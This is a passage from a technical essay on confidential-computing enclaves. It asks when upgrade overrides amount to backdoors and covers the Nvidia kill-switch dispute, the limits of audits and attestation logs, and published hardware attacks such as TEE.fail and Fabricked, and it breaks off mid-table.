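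The third premise treats the override as an ordinary part of the rule. Users who accept a rule with an exception have accepted the exception, but a power to approve any future program leaves open what those programs will do. When a user deposits a password, nobody can tell her what the seventh version of the code will do with it. The best reply is that people knowingly give others this kind of discretion all the time, for example when they appoint an executor or let a trustee manage their money. But they choose the executor or trustee, or at least know who it is. A user who accepts an open-ended override has accepted the judgement of its signers, so her acceptance becomes doubtful if those signers can appoint strangers to replace them.

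The two arguments share most of their factual premises, including that a published override gives its holders power and that users may know about it. They differ on whether "backdoor" should refer to that power or to a breach of what users agreed to. The disagreement largely disappears if the service states the exception clearly and users have a real choice, and it is widest if users can read the rule but cannot avoid it.

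### Six overrides compared

Suppose the custody company from the earlier examples can replace its enclave's code in one of six ways:

| Override | Hidden from users? | Can one party use it alone? | Do users accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator holds one published key | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Any three of five signers, all employed by one firm | The path is not, but the link between the signers may be | Yes | Only if they know about the link |
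| Independent signers, with notice and a way to leave | No | No | Yes, if they can leave in time |
| A path shown only to auditors | Yes | Depends on the keys | No |
| A path users can read but cannot refuse | No | Depends on the keys | No |
| Independent signers under a secret court order | The path is not, but its use is | Yes, if the court can reach enough signers | Not this use |

With **one published key**, the company can take every customer's money, and so can anyone who steals the key. If the company tells customers about this path, it would not be a backdoor under NIST's definition or Zdziarski's tests. Nor would it be one under Thomas and Francillon's definition for customers who understand the rule. Many people accept such an arrangement from a bank. But if the company advertises that "not even we can touch your funds", the argument from ability applies in full, because one person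 inside the company can take them.

**Five signers with one employer.** The firm's management can order three employees to sign, so this amounts to the single-key case. It is worse, though, because customers who see five keys in the published code may assume that five independent people hold them. The definition in *Backdoors* fits this case poorly, because the program behaves exactly as customers expect and their mistake is about who holds the keys. To disclose the override properly, the company would have to publish the signers' employer as well as their keys. Lit Protocol does better, since it openly calls its wallet "Lit-controlled".

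The argument that customers accepted the override is strongest when the signers work for different organisations, the company publishes each new program 30 days before it takes effect, and customers can move their money within two days. Customers agreed to the rule, can inspect each use of it, and can leave if they object. However, a customer who is in hospital for those 30 days can't leave, and someone could still steal enough of the signers' keys to misuse the override. These weaknesses are reasons to improve the rule, but "backdoor" is a poor name for it unless the company also claims that nobody can ever change the code.

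The same rule is less acceptable for secrets that people cannot take back, such as EConfidante's complaints, because the 30 days give those people only a warning.

A company might show an override path only to its auditors, saying that publication would help thieves or that its code is a trade secret. Because the company has documented the path for someone, a literal reading of NIST's definition could exclude it from being a backdoor. That reading would let any company escape the label by showing a document to one consultant. Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, the path is a backdoor because the developer knows about it and users don't. It also meets Zdziarski's tests if customers don't know that anyone has this power.

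The company could improve matters without publishing everything by telling customers that an emergency path exists, who controls it and what it can do, and by asking auditors to confirm that the description is complete. Customers would know about the power but not its details. They would also be relying on the auditors to have found every path, which is difficult to establish.

**A path users cannot refuse.** Suppose a city pays benefits only into accounts at this company, and the company publishes the override in full. A recipient can read every line but needs the money. NIST's definition does not cover this override because it is not hidden. The override fails Zdziarski's consent test, but it does not meet all three of his conditions because its purpose and controlling party are public. But the argument from acceptance loses its second premise, since using the only available service shows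 very little about whether a person agrees to its terms.

Calling this override a backdoor would suggest that more disclosure could fix the problem. The recipients instead need another way to be paid, or a say in who the signers are.

A court could order three of five independent signers to approve a program that gives one customer's key to the police, and forbid them to mention it. The customer would have known that three signers could change the code, but would have expected them to use their own judgement. Zdziarski discusses a close equivalent, in which a government secretly takes control of a legitimate update service. He concludes that the service becomes a backdoor because an undisclosed party now controls it for an undisclosed purpose, and adds that the manufacturer could be partly liable.

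Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, the override is still standard access because customers expected it. The new program that it lets in has a backdoor, because the developer deliberately included a function that customers don't know about.

The company can make such an order harder to keep secret. If the enclave accepts an approval only after it has been in a public log for 30 days, the signers cannot waive the notice, even if a court orders them to. If the build must also be reproducible and its source public, the police would have to publish the function or disguise it as a bug. Having signers in several countries makes it less likely that one court can reach enough of them, but it also lets more governments put pressure on at least one signer. Abelson and colleagues say conflicts between jurisdictions may be the greatest obstacle to government access in general, and ask whether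 a single keyholder could ever satisfy both the United States and China.

### Nvidia and the dispute over kill switches

That question became practical in 2025, when China accused the US company Nvidia of building remote controls into its AI chips. Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), which do much of the world's AI computing, and it designed one model, the H20, for Chinese customers to comply with US export restrictions. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documentation.

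In *Nvidia warns of disaster*, a repost of a news article, the regulator alleged "serious security issues" and claimed that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and "remotely shut down the technology". The reports describe no technical evidence for this.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in early August 2025 with a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was answering both China and US policymakers, some of whom had proposed controls that could disable chips remotely. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and kill switches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes his warning that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He also cited the Clipper chip as a cautionary tale.

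Reber's objections involve all three meanings of the word. He opposed controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", meaning hidden and unaccepted ones, and he opposed single points of control. A published kill switch that needed several independent approvals would avoid some of these objections, but in his post he rejected kill switches in general. He accepted software features that users control themselves, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Neither Nvidia's denial nor the regulator's accusation is proof, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in persuading Chinese buyers that its chips are safe.

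The US proposal that advanced furthest, the Chip Security Act, is about tracking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that chipmakers would have to track their chips' locations and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The draft allows for data centre inspections, written assurances from companies, or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

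In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Later that month or soon after, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology.

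By 11 November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final text. He did so just before a hearing on 3 December, according to the date in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so none of the three was law.

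A tracking rule of this kind is quite different from the power that China alleged. A chip that responds to a location signal reveals where it is, but does not let anyone read the customer's data or turn the chip off. Under NIST's definition, the signal would hardly be a backdoor even if it were secret, because it gives no access to the computer. Thomas and Francillon's definition includes access to privileged information, so the signal might qualify if it were secret, but not if a published law required it.

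Disclosure is unlikely to satisfy the Chinese regulator in either case. Chinese buyers would know from a US statute exactly what the chip reports and to whom, but they would have had no part in approving it. Nvidia's requirement for cloud providers raises a milder version of the same problem. The providers know about the tracking and can refuse it by giving up the chips, but accepting it counts as consent only if they have a reasonable alternative.

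### When each definition applies

The definitions and arguments set different conditions for calling an override a backdoor:

| Definition or argument | The override is a backdoor if | Which of the six overrides qualify |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | No documentation describes it, or the documentation does not count because users cannot see it | The path shown only to auditors, on the stricter reading |
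| Thomas and Francillon | Its developers included it on purpose and users do not expect it | The path shown only to auditors, and any other for users who believe that such access is impossible |
| Zdziarski | It subverts the disclosed purpose, lacks valid consent and is open to an undisclosed party, all at once | The path shown only to auditors, and the signers under a secret order |
| Solarium Commission | A deliberate way in is a "vulnerability" even when it works as described | All six or none, depending on that word |
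| TechTarget | It bypasses the system's customary protection | All six if that protection means "identical code only"; none if it includes the published exception |
| Argument from ability | Its holders can do what the service says nobody can do | Any of the six, if the promise leaves out the exception |
| Argument from acceptance | It is outside the published and measured code, or the people it affects could not refuse it | The path shown only to auditors, the path users cannot refuse, and the use under a secret order |

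## Whether an audit can rule out a hidden override

Suppose the custody company from the earlier examples tells its customers that its enclave's code can change only if three of five signers agree. The customers worry that there is a second route the company has not mentioned, so the company hires auditors, who report that they found none. To get from an attestation to the conclusion that no hidden override exists, customers have to accept five claims:

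1. A genuine processor is running an enclave with measurement $M$.
2. $M$ is the hash of a particular binary (the compiled program), and the enclave runs nothing else.
3. The company compiled that binary from the source code it published.
4. The source code gives nobody a way round the rules except the three-of-five path.
5. Five people who decide independently hold the five keys.

Attestation establishes only the first claim, and only if the hardware works. The other four need different evidence.

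### From the measurement to the source

Anyone who has the binary can compute its hash and compare it with $M$. A match shows that the enclave started with this program, but it may have loaded something else later, as WhatsApp's service did with its configuration files. A reviewer therefore has to list everything the enclave reads after launch and find out how the measured code checks it. Apple limits what a reviewer has to check in Private Cloud Compute by blocking any program that is not on a signed list. While a server is running, nobody can change that list and the server cannot compile new code.

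An audit also covers only one measurement. If auditors spend two months on $M_1$ and the company then releases $M_2$, customers have an audit of a program that no longer runs. For a service with weekly releases, such as WhatsApp's, fully auditing each release is unrealistic. Auditors can review just the differences between versions, which is much faster, but a small change can activate existing code that did nothing before.

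A reproducible build lets a reviewer check that a binary was built from the published source. Signal publishes instructions for building the SVR2 enclave in a Docker container, which packages the build tools. A reviewer can follow them and compare the resulting enclave's measurement with the one in Signal's app.

An audit can miss an override even when the measurement of the rebuilt code exactly matches the attested one. The build may download precompiled libraries, and the measurements will match even if nobody has read the libraries' source. The compiler may also insert code that appears in no source file, and everyone who uses the same compiler will reproduce the same altered binary. Reviewers can make such tampering much harder to hide by rebuilding the compiler from its own source with a second, unrelated compiler.

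Researchers can also skip the source and inspect the binary, which is the program that actually runs. Apple publishes the binaries of its Private Cloud Compute releases, including the firmware and boot program in unencrypted form, but only part of the source. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, that part includes the code for attestation and the code that enforces the log check on a user's device. Machine code takes far longer to read than source code because it lacks the programmer's names and comments.

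### From the source to its behaviour

Auditors can prove that an override exists by finding it, but if they find none, they may have missed one, and testing does little to rule that out. For example, a program might give the customers' signing key to anyone whose message starts with a certain 128-bit number. Testers who sent a billion random messages a second for a year would have about a one in $10^{22}$ chance of sending that number.

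Someone who reads the code can find the comparison with that number fairly easily. A missing check is harder to spot and looks like an ordinary mistake. CyberInsider reported in 2026 that researchers had found flaws, since repaired, in Signal's contact-discovery enclave that would have let a malicious host extract the enclave's private key. Such a flaw exposes users whether or not the developer intended it, although some definitions of a backdoor depend on intent.

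Formal verification can cover every possible input. For the custody company, a useful property would be:

$$\text{the enclave passes its key to code } M' \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{at least three of the five keys have signed } M'$$

A proof of this would rule out any secret trigger for a transfer, however well hidden. It would not rule out a trigger that made the existing code sign a false payment, or one that leaked the key bit by bit through the timing of its replies. Ruling out each of these requires its own condition, as in TRUVALT's taxi example.

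Proofs also take a lot of work, so developers tend to reserve them for small components. In May 2026 Apple published a blueprint for formally verifying corecrypto, its cryptographic library. Such a proof can show that the library encrypts and signs correctly, but it doesn't cover the code elsewhere in the program that controls who can use those functions.

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* mentions using different implementations as another remedy. If two teams write the program separately and each version holds half of the secret, a hidden path has to exist in both. This is probably the best protection against a single dishonest programmer, but the company has to pay for two programs and keep them compatible.

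### What a reviewer checks

Some parts of a program deserve attention because an override there can look like a normal feature:

| Part of the program | What the reviewer checks | Why a quick reading can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | Whether clients reject it, and whether the production build still contains test functions | On SGX, the same code has the same measurement in debug mode |
| Logs and error reports | Which values can leave the enclave at each level of detail | Printing a value looks like routine fault-finding |
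| Interpreters | Where scripts come from, and what the measured code demands before running them | The interpreter itself may be harmless and widely used |
| Configuration options | What the most harmful permitted value would do | The usual value is safe |
| Built-in keys | What a signature from each key allows, and who holds the key | A key is just a string of random-looking bytes |

The first two rows often go together. TEE_HEE's developers used the debug log for their timed release of the agent's passwords. They announced this, but in another program the same few lines could be mistaken for a forgotten diagnostic message. Signal's build produces separate debug and production enclaves, so a reviewer has to confirm that the app accepts only the production one.

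Apple went further and left out remote shells and debugging tools. It also replaced general-purpose logging with a fixed set of reviewed fields. Administrators usually rely on these tools during an outage, but Apple argues that it is exceptionally difficult to limit what they can do with that access. Leaving the tools out also gives reviewers less code to search, but makes it harder for Apple's staff to find out why a server failed.

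Configuration can hide an override when the code accepts too wide a range of values. Suppose a recovery service reads its limit on PIN guesses from a file and accepts any number. Whoever edits the file can raise the limit from ten to ten million, which is enough to try every six-digit PIN, even though the code contains no explicit override. According to Connell and colleagues, Signal's enclaves attest to security-relevant configuration as well as code, so the reviewer has to check that the developers classified the right settings as security-relevant.

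The company needs to explain any key built into the code. The custody program might contain five signers' keys and a sixth that checks "support messages". If nobody can tell the reviewer who holds the sixth key and what those messages can do, the reviewer should report it as an override. A root certificate needs even more care because its holder can issue any number of further keys, so a short list of approvers may allow an unlimited number of them.

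### Five keys and five people

After all these checks, a reviewer may be confident that the code requires three of five keys, but no attestation can show that five different people hold them.

Five people could each have generated a key pair and sent the custody company the public half. Alternatively, the company's director could have run the same key generator five times and kept all the private halves. The public keys are equally random in both cases, and the code, the attestation and any later signatures don't show which happened. A test that uses only this data will therefore give the same results either way, no matter how good the auditor is. A formal proof of the code has the same limitation.

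An auditor could ask for a fresh signature from each key, but the director could provide all five. Some security devices can attest that a private key was generated inside them and cannot be extracted. That would prove that there are five devices, but the director could have all of them.

The evidence has to come from outside the system. Auditors can meet the signers and watch each one generate a key. The signers can publish their public keys on their own websites, and their employers can confirm who they are. Faking all this would take several people's cooperation, so these checks are strong evidence for the day of the meeting. A week later, a signer might lend the device holding the key to a colleague or start approving whatever the director recommends. Auditors can repeat the meeting every year and read the signers' contracts, but they can't verify that a signer will refuse a bad request.

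### What published audits have covered

Connell and colleagues write that NCC Group, a security consultancy, audited the deployment of SVR2, the version that most likely still handles Signal's account recovery. They cite no report, and NCC Group's *Reports*, a selection of its public work from 2019 to 2025, lists none on Signal. The word "deployment" suggests the auditors examined more than source code. Without a public report, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors rebuilt the enclave, compared its measurement with the one in the app, or examined how Signal approves new versions. The audit gives some confidence in Signal's engineering, but it is not evidence about any particular one of the five claims.

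Audits whose scope is public often check less than would be needed to rule out a hidden override. In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group to review the design of the Nitro System, the platform beneath Nitro enclaves. NCC Group's *Public Reports* describes this as an architecture review focused on specific claims AWS had made about the system's programming interfaces. Such a review can show whether the design supports those claims, but it does not require anyone to read all the code or check that Amazon's servers run it.

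Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026*, cover much more of the chain. They work for the security firm Cure53 and tested ExpressAI, an AI service that uses enclaves. They examined:

- the user interface and the encryption on the user's side;
- the servers and their login rules;
- the enclave and its attestation;
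- the cryptography and the handling of keys;
- the configuration of the virtual machines and the AWS accounts, including which accounts have which permissions.

The testers had access to the source code for the first four. The fifth comes closest to addressing who could trigger an override, though several people may share an account, or one person may control several accounts.

Apple also publishes an audit of its organisation in a SOC 3 report, a type of public report on whether an organisation's internal controls work. *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which is part of that report, covers the system that prepares servers for Private Cloud Compute, from May 2025 to April 2026. This kind of audit can find staff who bypass an approval step, which reading the code would not reveal, but it would not find a harmful function in a release that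 went through every approval.

A simple calculation shows why scope matters so much. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the program contains a hidden override, and $d$ the probability that the auditors would find it. If they report nothing, the remaining probability is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

If there is a 5% chance that a hidden override exists ($p$) and an 80% chance that an audit would find it ($d$), a clean report reduces the risk to about 1.0%. If the auditors examine only half of the places where an override could be, their overall chance of finding it falls to 40%, and the remaining risk is 3.1%. A clean report from a second, independent team would reduce that only to 2.7% if the team examined the same half, but to 1.0% if it examined the other half. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for any audit with a limited scope. A customer who reads two clean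 reports should check whether they cover the same parts of the system.

### A framework that logs all the code it runs

Some designers accept that audits will miss things and try to make every change visible, so that people can keep checking after launch. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* bases its approach on the public logs of website certificates, which let others discover a bad certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing one.

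The fixed framework described earlier is, in effect, an interpreter that loads unmeasured code on purpose. It contains the developer's public key and runs any program with a valid signature from that key. Before it starts a new program, it notifies the clients and sends them the program's hash. With $d_i$ for the hash of version $i$, each value in its log depends on the one before:

$$L_i = H(L_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i)$$

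Changing an old log entry would change every later hash. The service runs on several kinds of enclave, each with its own copy of the log, and a client asks all of them for the current hash and the history. If even one enclave is honest, its answer will contradict any false one, and the client can publish the conflicting answers as proof. In a prototype on AWS Nitro, the time to produce one part of a shared signature rose from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds, mostly because of the sandbox.

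Suppose a service splits users' backup keys among three such enclaves, and an attacker steals the developer's signing key. At noon the attacker sends a program that reveals whatever it can read. All three frameworks accept the signature, notify the clients, log the hash and start the program. Within seconds the attacker has all three shares of every key. A user who sees the notice at 12:05 can prove what happened and may still be able to move her money to a new wallet before the attacker takes it, but she can't make the old key secret again.

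The design includes no waiting period between the notice and the start of the new program. Splitting the secret among different types of hardware therefore gives no protection against whoever controls the update key. The paper concedes that the design offers only limited protection against a malicious developer, who could insert backdoors that are very hard to detect. It suggests that developers of highly sensitive applications might give up the power to update. But it criticises cryptocurrency custody firms whose customers cannot check the original setup, and notes that a firm that locks itself out of its machines can no longer repair them.

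An update delay enforced by the framework would be a better compromise for many services. Because the developer cannot replace the framework, a stolen update key would not be enough to remove the delay, and users who read the notice would have time to withdraw. They would still need someone to recognise that the new program was harmful.

### A version history inside the attestation

Castes and Bugnion (2022), in *Attestable Software Versioning for Stateful Confidential Computing*, address services such as confidential databases, which have to pass their data to each new version. In their design, the attestation carries a list of the versions that came before. If the operator ran versions 1, 3 and 4 and is about to start version 5, the new enclave's history is

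$$H_B = [M_1, M_3, M_4, M_5]$$

Before launch, the operator writes this history into the enclave's last memory pages, so the measurement covers it. As in MAGE, a client starts from an unfinished hash of the code. The client finishes the hash without the history to get the code's usual measurement, and with the history to get the value in the attestation. The client can then tell which code is running and that nobody has altered the history since launch.

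An old enclave A transfers its data to a new enclave B only if

$$H_A \subset H_B \subset W$$

where $W$ is a list of authorised versions that a trusted outsider keeps, and $\subset$ means that the longer list contains every entry of the shorter one in the same order. The operator must add a version to $W$ before moving any data to it.

A user checks the version history at each connection. If it contains a version she distrusts, she can refuse to send anything new, but that version has already had access to the data she stored earlier. Castes and Bugnion let users either approve versions themselves or rely on the public record to hold the operator accountable, but only approval in advance can keep stored data away from a bad version.

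The history also records only an enclave's ancestors, not every enclave that received the data. Suppose $W$ is $[M_1, M_2, M_3]$ and $M_2$ leaks everything. The operator starts two successors to the first enclave, one with the history $[M_1, M_2]$ and one with $[M_1, M_3]$. Both satisfy the rule, since the operator may skip versions. If the first enclave sends its data to both, users who connect to $M_3$ see a history without $M_2$, while $M_2$ leaks its copy of the data. Castes and Bugnion describe no rule that limits an enclave to one transfer. Users could still find $M_2$ in the list of authorised versions, so they need to read that list as well as the history.

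Castes and Bugnion, who were still building a prototype in 2022, assume that the published software contains no backdoor or directly exploitable bug, and they write that any breach of trust would be evident in the published files. The claim about breaches is too optimistic, because the files would contain the evidence but a reader could easily take code with a missing check to be harmless.

### Apple's public log of releases

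Apple's log covers Private Cloud Compute, which keeps no user data after answering a request. A harmful release could therefore read only the requests that arrive while it is running, whereas a harmful version of a database could read years of records.

Outsiders can inspect and run the software listed in this log, as well as compare hashes. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing the releases, checking that the log is consistent, downloading the binaries and starting a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. The virtual machine runs the server software with only minor changes, so researchers can watch how it handles a test request. Apple pays rewards for important findings.

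An audit is limited by the 90 days that Apple allows itself before publishing a release. If a user sends ten requests a day, Apple publishes a harmful release on the last permitted day, and researchers need another ten days to find the fault, the release could have read about 1,000 of that user's requests by then. The user can protect later requests by no longer using the service, but can't recall the earlier ones. Someone who watches only the log would have seen the entry on the first day, but it would have shown them only a hash.

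In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, with processors from Intel and Nvidia. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries there too, and adds an append-only record of the hardware in use. Google Cloud describes the software on the host machines as open source, which should make that layer easier to review. Apple wrote that the protections would be completed gradually during a summer preview, so a researcher who checked the system in its first weeks might not have found the full design in place.

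Apple also kept complete control over the software. Users' devices trust only releases that Apple has approved, wherever the servers are. A researcher who finds a harmful release can warn the public and persuade people to turn the feature off, but Apple's published design gives outsiders no way to make devices reject that release.

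## Hardware flaws and hardware vendors as ways around the policy

Every upgrade rule described so far relies on correctly signed attestations being accurate. As Green pointed out about Signal's enclaves, anyone with a single leaked attestation key can sign a report containing any measurement they choose.

EConfidante's old enclave requires special signatures only if the successor's measurement differs from its own. Someone forging an attestation would claim the same measurement, and so wouldn't need those signatures. The forger would still need leases from $k$ administrators, which is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the hardware.

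A hardware break is therefore a second route to the secret, alongside the quorum. If $h$ is the yearly chance that someone breaks the hardware beneath a service, and the two routes are independent, the total risk is

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_{\text{capture}})(1 - h)$$

If $h$ is 2%, an invented figure, the total is about 2.1% with a 3-of-5 quorum and 2.0% with a 6-of-8 quorum. The larger quorum makes the service only slightly safer, even though it is almost 3,000 times harder to capture.

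### Attackers who can touch the machine

In 2025 two research groups published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device fitted between a server's memory modules and their sockets.

The first group's WireTap attack worked on an older generation of Intel server processors. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack needed less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could forge SGX attestations. The researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received its seed. The attack did not involve Secret Network's upgrade rules, which apply only to new measurements.

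The same group then attacked newer processors in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They again spent less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, but they needed physical access and control of the operating system. They obtained the key that certifies attestation keys on an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched platform, and could use it to sign reports for any SGX or TDX program. They defeated the protection of every application that relies on dstack, and ran AI workloads outside any enclave while presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer.

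Chuang and colleagues took a Secret Network node's private key directly from its enclave, without forging an attestation, and used it to get the network's master key. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Battering RAM, the second group's attack, also extracts secrets from protected memory.

The vendors do not plan to fix this weakness. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could repair the memory encryption in existing processors. The weakness dates from a design change that let enclaves use up to 1 TB of encrypted memory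 instead of 512 MB.

Both companies expect the operator to guard the building. That is reasonable for a hospital renting servers from a large cloud company, but many blockchain networks let anyone join as an operator from anywhere and use enclaves because they don't trust the operators.

### Attackers who run the host

Guarding a data center does not protect against an attack by the company that runs it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that breaks AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access. The attacker controls the motherboard's start-up firmware and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. A cloud host controls both, and AMD's security model treats both as untrusted. The attacker can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, switch on debug mode and forge attestation reports.

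Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported the flaw behind their Fabricked attack to AMD in August 2025. AMD acknowledged the flaw and published guidance in April 2026, with firmware updates for three processor generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers had confirmed the attack only on the newest of the three. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack from ETH Zurich, which uses the same AMD security processor to compromise the memory it should protect.

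*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a more lasting compromise, a software-only extraction of the root seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD's firmware derives each attestation key from the firmware version and secrets in the chip, to stop an outdated machine from passing as a patched one. Somebody with the seed could presumably derive the key for any version. A relying party that requires the latest firmware could then receive a valid signature from a machine that doesn't run it.

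### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A client can also verify a genuine enclave but send its secret to someone else. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, studied services that deliver the attestation while the client and server are setting up their encrypted connection. Using ProVerif, a tool that checks security protocols, they modelled seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine attestation from another machine.

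The public catalogue of software flaws lists this one as CVE-2026-33697. The attacker needs the temporary private key that the enclave uses for the connection. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that the attestation authenticates that key but not the connection itself, so anyone who has the key can impersonate the enclave. The user's secret then goes to the attacker, even though the processor has no flaw and the measurement and the hardware's signature are both genuine.

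How serious this is depends on how easily the temporary key can leak. Sakurai argues that in a well-built service only a physical attack would expose it, but his argument leaves out bugs in the enclave's program. Sardar and colleagues include other causes, such as poor random numbers or a copied machine that generates the same key twice. Programs do have such faults, so their assumption seems more realistic.

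The official entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, on AMD and Intel hardware. Sardar and colleagues first reported the flaw in October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it that December. In September 2026 another supplier, Privasys, adopted the remedy Sardar and colleagues recommend, which is to send the attestation after the connection is complete. They consider Meta's AI service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast still vulnerable. This is their own assessment in a working draft, although a peer-reviewed conference has accepted the technical paper behind it.

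*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows a related attack that redirects the client to a different server without touching the temporary key. The client may lose little if that server runs the same code in a sound enclave, but everything the client sends is exposed if the server has an interposer attached.

Published severity scores are a poor guide to these risks. CVE-2026-33697 scores 7.5 out of 10 and Fabricked scores 5.9, while TEE.fail has no score, probably because the vendors exclude physical attacks. For a custody company whose operator is dishonest, TEE.fail could easily be the worst of the three.

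### What a hardware vendor can do alone

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes enclaves as separating the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. The protection depends on those parties not working together. The vendor, which secures the chip, has three powers that no upgrade policy covers.

The hardware vendor vouches for the attestation keys. Sakurai writes that the vendor knows each key, or the secret from which the key derives. A vendor could therefore forge a report for any measurement without an interposer or a leak. To use the forged report, it would still have to reach an enclave that hands over secrets, or get between a client and the real server. That is easy on a network that anyone may join. With EConfidante, the vendor would also need leases from the administrators.

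The vendor also writes the processor's microcode and firmware. Only AMD controls the firmware of its security processor, according to Schlüter and colleagues, and a harmful version could ignore the memory protection or report a false measurement. But the operator of a server has to install that version, so a vendor and an operator together can get around any written policy. A government with authority over both might order them to do so. According to Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of a news report, it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own enclaves.

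The third power is deciding which processors count as trustworthy. A vendor can freeze a service by revoking the certificate of a machine the service relies on, without a vote by the signers. A vendor can also act too slowly. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022 vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. Intel revoked the genuine key behind a TEE.fail demonstration that produced fake attestations on request, but warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the demonstration used an old stored revocation list and would still accept the fake attestations.

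A hardware vendor cannot read a running enclave's memory or obtain a sealed file from the operator's disk without the operator's help. It also cannot produce the signers' signatures, though a forged attestation report may make them unnecessary.

*Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) suggests that manufacturers probably would not attack their own products indiscriminately, but warns that the risk is not zero. An attack on everyone would ruin the vendor's business if it came out. That reassurance is much weaker if a secret court order makes the vendor forge one report against one service, because few people would be able to notice it.

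### When the broken processor is the emergency

Designers write overrides for events such as hardware breaks, when secrets need to move quickly to safer machines. But the old enclave uses attestation to identify its successor, and attestation no longer works after the break.

Suppose the custody company's enclave $M_1$ passes the customers' signing key to any program that three of five signers have approved. The signers learn that attackers can forge attestation reports for its processor model, so they approve $M_2$, a version for new machines, and publish the approval. An attacker who can reach the old enclave can now use a forged report to pose as $M_2$, attach the signers' genuine approval and receive the key. The attacker could also have obtained the key before the vote by posing as another copy of $M_1$.

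How far the old enclave can still rely on an attestation depends on the fault. If one key has leaked, a current revocation list excludes it, provided that the operator cannot give the enclave an old list. If the fault is in firmware, as with Fabricked, the enclave can require a patched version, but only if the developers of $M_1$ included from the start a minimum version number that the signers can raise. This check is unreliable on processors whose root seed has leaked, and it does not help against interposers because no patched version exists.

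The signers can guard against forged attestations by approving a particular machine. They go to the new server, have its enclave generate a key pair in front of them, and sign the public key together with the measurement. The old enclave then encrypts the customers' key to that public key only. Approving every machine with the right measurement is more convenient in ordinary times, but here it would let in someone who can forge an attestation. The developers would also need to include an emergency mode that requires these signatures even when the new program has the same measurement as the old one, since the normal rule requires none in that case.

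In normal operation, attestation stops the signers from sending the key to anything except the code they approved. In the emergency mode, they could sign a public key from a laptop, and the old enclave would encrypt the customers' key for it. An upgrade override without reliable attestation therefore lets the signers release the secret to anyone, so switching the mode on and using it should each require at least as many signatures as a release.

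None of this makes a secret safe again once an attacker has read it. The custody company's best response may be to generate a new signing key on sound hardware and have the old enclave send all the money to the new address. This is an ordinary payment, so it needs no key transfer, and it works if the company moves the money before the thief does. EConfidante has no equivalent, because a new key does not protect old complaints that somebody can already decrypt.

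### How the remedies hold up

Four remedies could reduce the damage from a hardware break. Their value depends on who the attacker is:

| Remedy | Outsider with a stolen attestation key | Dishonest cloud host | Hardware vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
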